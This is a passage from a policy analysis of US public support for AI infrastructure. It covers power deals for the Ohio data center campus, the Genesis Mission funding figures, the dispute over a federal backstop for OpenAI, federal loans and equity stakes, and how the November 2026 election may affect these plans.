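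Governments are much more involved in the power supply. SB Energy is paying $4.2 billion for transmission lines, but the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) attributes $33.3 billion for 9.2 GW of gas plants to Japanese funding, part of the $550 billion that Japan promised to invest in the United States under a trade deal. According to SB Energy's securities filing, quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Route 23, Ohio* (2026), a vehicle owned jointly by the US Commerce Department and an entity of Japan's state-owned development bank would own the plants. Yet the company also states in the filing that it has no agreement, binding or non-binding, with any government on funding or building them.

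The clearest public concession comes from local government. Terms that Pike County (2026) released for comment in November would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years. In return, the company would pay $1.5 billion over time if it builds all 17 planned data centers. It would pay another $300 million, in three installments, if a new port authority exempts its construction materials from sales tax.

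Eight months after the groundbreaking, satellite images showed cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to come online in 2028 and construction to last until 2032. The Energy Department is repeating the model at Paducah, Kentucky, another former enrichment site. *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) reports plans for a $100 billion campus there.

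### Is this help a subsidy?

The first argument for calling faster permitting a subsidy is its monetary value. At Epoch AI's prices, a permit that let OpenAI switch on the first 800 MW of chips six months sooner would save about $3.4 billion, as much as a large grant.

A company can benefit from a government decision without being subsidized, so a better test of a subsidy is whether someone else loses something. Supporters of the Action Plan argue that nobody does, because the government is only removing delays it created. This is convincing for FAST-41. If two agencies stop asking for the same study in turn, the developer saves time and the public loses nothing.

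It is less convincing for the rules themselves. A looser air-quality rule may let a developer install cheaper turbines, but people downwind then breathe dirtier air. The saving is partly a transfer from them, though it never appears in the federal budget. How much of the plan is subsidy in this sense depends on which rules agencies relax and how much good those rules were doing.

The help is also selective. A developer with an 80 MW data center doesn't automatically qualify under Trump's order, so it may wait longer for permits than a larger rival. Access to federal land is similarly selective. According to SB Energy's filing, the power lines near Portsmouth have spare capacity partly because the enrichment plant closed. Such capacity is scarce and very valuable, so a fair rent would reflect that.

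The gas plants are the hardest to describe as removing a barrier. Private developers could build them but would have to raise $33 billion. The US government instead obtained the money through a trade negotiation, and it intends to own part of the plants. This is a public investment if the plants charge enough for electricity to cover their full cost and a normal return, but if they charge less, the US and Japanese governments are subsidizing OpenAI's power. Either way, the plants would account for only about 7% of the campus's reported cost, and companies would still have to pay for nearly all of the computing.

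### Household power bills

The sharpest political dispute is over whether households will pay for new energy infrastructure for AI through their electricity bills. In March 2026 Trump asked technology companies to commit to developing their own power generation (Newsday, 2026). The administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge is meant to keep these costs off other customers' bills. The Energy Department predicts that the Portsmouth project will help lower local rates.

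That could happen, because a large new customer shares the fixed costs of the existing grid, which leaves less for everyone else to pay. SB Energy has also promised to make its spare power available, and AEP Ohio, the local utility, has said the data center customer will pay for the new lines.

Bills could still go up, because a huge new customer can raise the price of power even if it pays for lines and plants. Ohio belongs to a regional market, where higher demand in one place can raise wholesale prices for households several states away. The first 800 MW will rely largely on existing AEP equipment in 2028, and the first gas plant won't begin operating until the third quarter of that year at the earliest. If the campus starts before the plant does, it will compete with households for the same supply. By a rough calculation, running 9.2 GW of gas plants around the clock would also use 1%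 to 2% of the gas the country consumes, which would push up gas prices at least a little.

The emergency powers that Trump offered in January 2025 can also raise electricity bills. That May, the Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its planned closing date, and customers in the region pay the extra cost.

AEP plans to build about 50 miles of very high-voltage line to serve the campus. If OpenAI leaves early and SB Energy can't pay, Ohio's regulators will have to decide whether AEP's shareholders or its other customers cover the rest of the line's cost.

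## Public money and public risk: the Genesis Mission, guarantees and equity stakes

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with an executive order that compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But the mission is about using AI for science, not building AGI, and it aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The Energy Department is building a platform that gives researchers shared access to data, AI models and the department's supercomputers.

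The Genesis Mission had no defined budget when Trump announced it (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). In December 2025, the Energy Department announced a first investment of over $320 million (Jamison, *DOE Announces $320M Investment to Advance Genesis Mission AI*, 2025).

### The $5 billion for Genesis

The White House announced a much larger figure on July 22, 2026, in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). More than 15 agencies promised research grants, datasets and facilities for problems such as childhood cancer, grid planning and the manufacture of weapons parts. The White House didn't give a time period for the $5 billion or separate new money from old. Kovac reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee the same day that the money would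 come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. That suggests agencies are mostly redirecting money they already had or expected to get.

The agencies' own figures account for about half of the total. The agency figures below come from Smith's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (2026), the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), and the Department of the Interior's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission*.

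| Agency | Commitment | Period | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Over $1.5 billion | $200 million in fiscal 2026, $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027 | Military research, including biosecurity |
| NSF | Up to about $560 million | No common period | 20 automated laboratories ($380 million); datasets and data systems |
| Energy | Over $250 million | Three years for the largest award | 278 research projects |
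| Interior | About $110 million | Fiscal 2025 and 2026 | Data on water, minerals and ecosystems |
| NASA | Over $100 million | "The next few years" | Analysis of space data |

These sums come to about $2.5 billion, and more than half of that is defense money for fiscal 2027, which Congress hadn't appropriated when the Pentagon promised it. Interior's share, which may not count toward the $5 billion, includes money for fiscal 2025. That year ended almost two months before Trump signed the order, so some of the money must be for work already under way.

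Very little of the $5 billion is clearly for compute. Skinner (2026) gives one of the few explicit sums, $30 million in 2026 and a projected $150 million in 2027 for a Defense Department computing environment for biosecurity. At Epoch AI's prices, the combined $180 million would pay for about 5 MW of data center. Even the full $5 billion would buy only about 130 MW, a small fraction of one large commercial site.

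The 278 projects are ordinary research grants in form. The Energy Department chose them from more than 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The awards total roughly $300 million, based on the largest, which provides $60 million over three years for AI in nuclear energy and which AIP puts at about a fifth of the total. Skinner's description of the projects as sharing up to $5 billion therefore can't be right. The department added $159 million in second-phase awards in October, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

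### Who supplies the computers

The Energy Department announced several new AI supercomputers in October 2025, a month before Genesis began. Nvidia and Oracle agreed to build Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and a smaller machine, both at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise agreed to build two more at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for about $1 billion in public and private money. An Energy Department official told Reuters that under the AMD deal the department would host the machines, the companies would supply the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. On those terms the companies probably own much of the hardware, whereas the government owned the Manhattan Project's plants.

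Solstice is large for a public machine. Each of its Blackwell chips does the work of two or three H100s, so Solstice is equivalent to perhaps 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Stargate's New Mexico site to have about 20 times as much computing power.

Companies are also giving Genesis computing time. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) valued its partners' commitments at over $800 million, including cloud credits, access to models, staff expertise and some direct funding. By October, 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. If the companies valued the credits at list prices, supplying them will cost less than $2.4 billion. Even at face value, the pledges equal only about three weeks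 of Anthropic's spending on compute. Still, within Genesis, much of the support goes from the AI companies to the government.

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, wants to buy far more. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion request for fiscal 2027 to build secure data centers at several sites and fill them with government-owned chips. At Epoch AI's prices, that would pay for almost 0.8 GW of data center capacity, though secure buildings cost more. It is about a quarter of Berg and Ho's yardstick for the Manhattan Project's peak year. This "AI Arsenal" is the closest the administration has come to proposing direct spending on AGI-scale compute. However, its stated purpose is to run AI for the military and other agencies, and chips spread over several sites are less suited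 to one very large training run.

A separate budget line contains a $4.2 billion request for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", which had no funding in earlier years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. The two requests may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice.

### What Congress has been willing to fund

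The AI Arsenal request relies on a $350 billion package of "mandatory" defense money, outside the annual spending bills. Republicans would have to pass the package through reconciliation, which needs only a simple Senate majority. Lackey (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that leading Republican appropriators were already unenthusiastic about the idea by July. Lackey's company sells AI software to the Pentagon and would benefit from more funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular defense bill, so parts of the request could be funded without reconciliation.

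Genesis has also had trouble getting money from Congress. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers rejected the request, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would instead allow about $468 million for Genesis work in three of the department's offices. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding". A stopgap law keeps the department at 2026 spending levels until December 11.

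Meanwhile, Kratsios told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 under the administration's plans. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the request for NSF at $4.0 billion, down $4.8 billion from 2026. That cut is nearly as large as the entire Genesis commitment. The request for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the government's AI testing center, is 54% lower, although about two-thirds of the drop comes from one-time projects that are ending. The testing center would get more money.

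Congress may refuse these cuts, but they weaken the claim that Genesis is a great national investment in science. More computing is of limited use to a laboratory that has lost the people who run its experiments. AIP reported that Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, welcomed the mission but warned that grant terminations, firings and a proposed cut to the Energy Department's science office would undermine it.

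### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, started a controversy over federal guarantees when she told a Wall Street Journal event that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She said a federal "backstop" would make borrowing cheaper and let OpenAI fund more of each project with debt.

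The extra debt matters as much as the lower interest rate. Suppose lenders provide $45 billion for the hypothetical $50 billion cluster described earlier, instead of $40 billion, because of a guarantee. If the company collapses and the assets sell for $20 billion, the shareholders' loss falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, while the government's rises from $20 billion to $25 billion.

Friar soon wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI wasn't seeking a government backstop and that using the word "backstop" had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major developers of advanced models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that the administration still wanted to make permitting and power generation easier.

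Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. He acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for American chip factories. He also supported governments building and owning computing power for their own use and keeping the profits.

Altman's denial didn't rule out tax relief. In a letter to the White House on October 27, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. If the whole $50 billion cluster in the earlier example qualified, the Treasury would forgo $17.5 billion. The official cost of guaranteeing $40 billion of the cluster's debt was $4 billion. The tax credit drew less anger than the backstop but would probably have cost the public more, because companies would collect it on successful projects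 too.

Sacks's argument works well if one company fails, but less well in an industry-wide slump, when the other developers would also be short of money. OpenAI's landlords, lenders and chip supplier depend on its payments, and Nvidia has agreed to cover up to $105 billion of lease losses at Portsmouth alone. In a slump, officials who had promised no bailout would face strong pressure to change their minds.

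### Federal loans for power

The government was already financing electricity projects when Sacks made his promise. In October 2025 the Energy Department guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by a subsidiary of the utility AEP to rebuild about 5,000 miles of power lines. A month later it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years. These loans help AI companies, but they are much less risky for the public than loans for chips would be, because other customers could use the power lines if AI demand fell and reactors last longer than servers.

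The Defense Department could eventually lend on a much larger scale. Congress has given its Office of Strategic Capital up to $200 billion in lending authority, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $20 billion to cover the expected losses. At an expected loss of 10%, that would be enough for five loans of $40 billion each. The office is supposed to finance technologies and supply chains critical to defense, such as minerals, so officials would have to decide whether a commercial AI cluster qualified. Congress also has yet to approve the $350 billion package that includes the $20 billion.

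### Owning shares without funding compute

In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The deal gave taxpayers a possible return but added little to what Intel could spend, because the money came from federal awards the company was already due to receive, including $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the 2022 CHIPS Act.

The administration has since extended the model. The Congressional Research Service lists planned investments of $2 billion in nine quantum computing companies and $874 million in seven semiconductor companies. The Defense Department also wants $1 billion for an investment fund that could buy stakes in businesses including makers of AI hardware. Trump reportedly talked with the AI industry in 2026 about government stakes in AI companies, but as of July nobody had published details.

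A Senate bill, S. 4825, would go much further by requiring certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of 50% of their equity to a public fund run by a seven-member commission. The fund would pay money directly to the public as it grew, and the government would get voting rights and seats on the companies' boards. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional, probably under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without fair compensation.

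Under the bill, the fund would receive shares worth $200 billion in a company worth $400 billion, but the company would receive no money to buy chips. If the government instead paid $50 billion for newly issued shares, it would own about 11% of the company, and the company could build a $50 billion cluster. A forced transfer might reduce private spending on compute, because investors who feared a second transfer would demand a higher return.

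Supporters of the bill could fairly answer that its purpose is to share AI's wealth and give the public a say in how companies use it, not to finance data centers. Half the votes could give the government great influence over a cluster it did not pay for. That is a reason to judge the bill as a measure of ownership and control rather than as evidence that Congress wants to fund compute.

### Should the public pay?

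The security case for public money now draws on more than the AGI race. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee found that American companies are adopting Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt, because they are cheap and good. State funds and subsidized compute help the Chinese developers survive heavy losses. The committees recommend building an American alternative, but that recommendation isn't a strong argument for the largest possible cluster. They also conclude that much of China's progress comes from copying the abilities of American models, so a bigger federal training run might give Chinese developers more to copy. A better security argument is that the government needs secure computers for secret work, and companies have little reason to build them unless the government pays for them.

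Public science has a similar claim, since a company may see little profit in a model for a rare childhood cancer. Donated computing credits weaken the case for buying computers, at least for now. But the credits run out, and laboratories that build their work around one company's tools may find it expensive to switch. If agencies can't afford their own computers, they could at least buy computing time through open competition.

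Citizens Against Government Waste, a taxpayer group, argues for a hands-off federal role in *Artificial Intelligence The Smart Way Is Stay Out of the Way* (2026), and points to technology companies' promises to pay for their own power. US investment in AI is near $600 billion this year, so a subsidy would often pay for something companies were going to build anyway. That investment may not last, though. The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with earlier ones in canals, railways and internet companies, many of which ended in a crash. Public funding could keep important research going in a slump, which is a reason to have a plan ready but doesn't justify adding public money at the top of a boom.

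Even without a guarantee, the public is exposed to AI losses. Eight large technology companies make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500 share index, so a crash would hurt pensions and tax receipts. This exposure is an argument for charging companies for an explicit guarantee now instead of improvising a rescue later. But a guarantee also encourages companies to borrow more, which makes the crash bigger, and a fee high enough to discourage this borrowing would remove much of the guarantee's appeal.

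The best argument for equity over grants and cheap loans is that the public should share in the profit if it takes the risk. But taxpayers already have something like a stake, because the federal corporate tax takes 21% of taxable profits. Owning shares also gives the government a conflict of interest. The Commerce Department holds the government's stake in Intel and also decides whether Intel's rivals may export their chips. Nvidia and AMD reportedly received permission to sell to China only after they agreed to share the revenue with the government. Open bidding and published terms would reduce the favoritism, but they can't remove it while the government owns part of a company and regulates its competitors.

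### After the November 2026 election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choices. Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, data centers and the industry's ties to the White House. A federal guarantee or a stake in an AI company would therefore attract close scrutiny.

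Republicans control the outgoing Congress until early January. They could still settle the 2027 budget before the stopgap law expires on December 11, but if they pass another short extension, Democrats will help write the final bills. The $350 billion defense package has even less time, because after January it would need Democratic votes to pass. The change in Congress may matter less for Genesis, since a Republican Congress already rejected the $1.2 billion request and Gil has sought support from both parties.

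S. 4825 will expire with the old Congress unless the Senate passes it and the House agrees within weeks. Its supporters can reintroduce it in January, but 56 senators are too few to overcome a filibuster, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto. A new law to take equity in AI companies, or to pay for their compute, would still need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.
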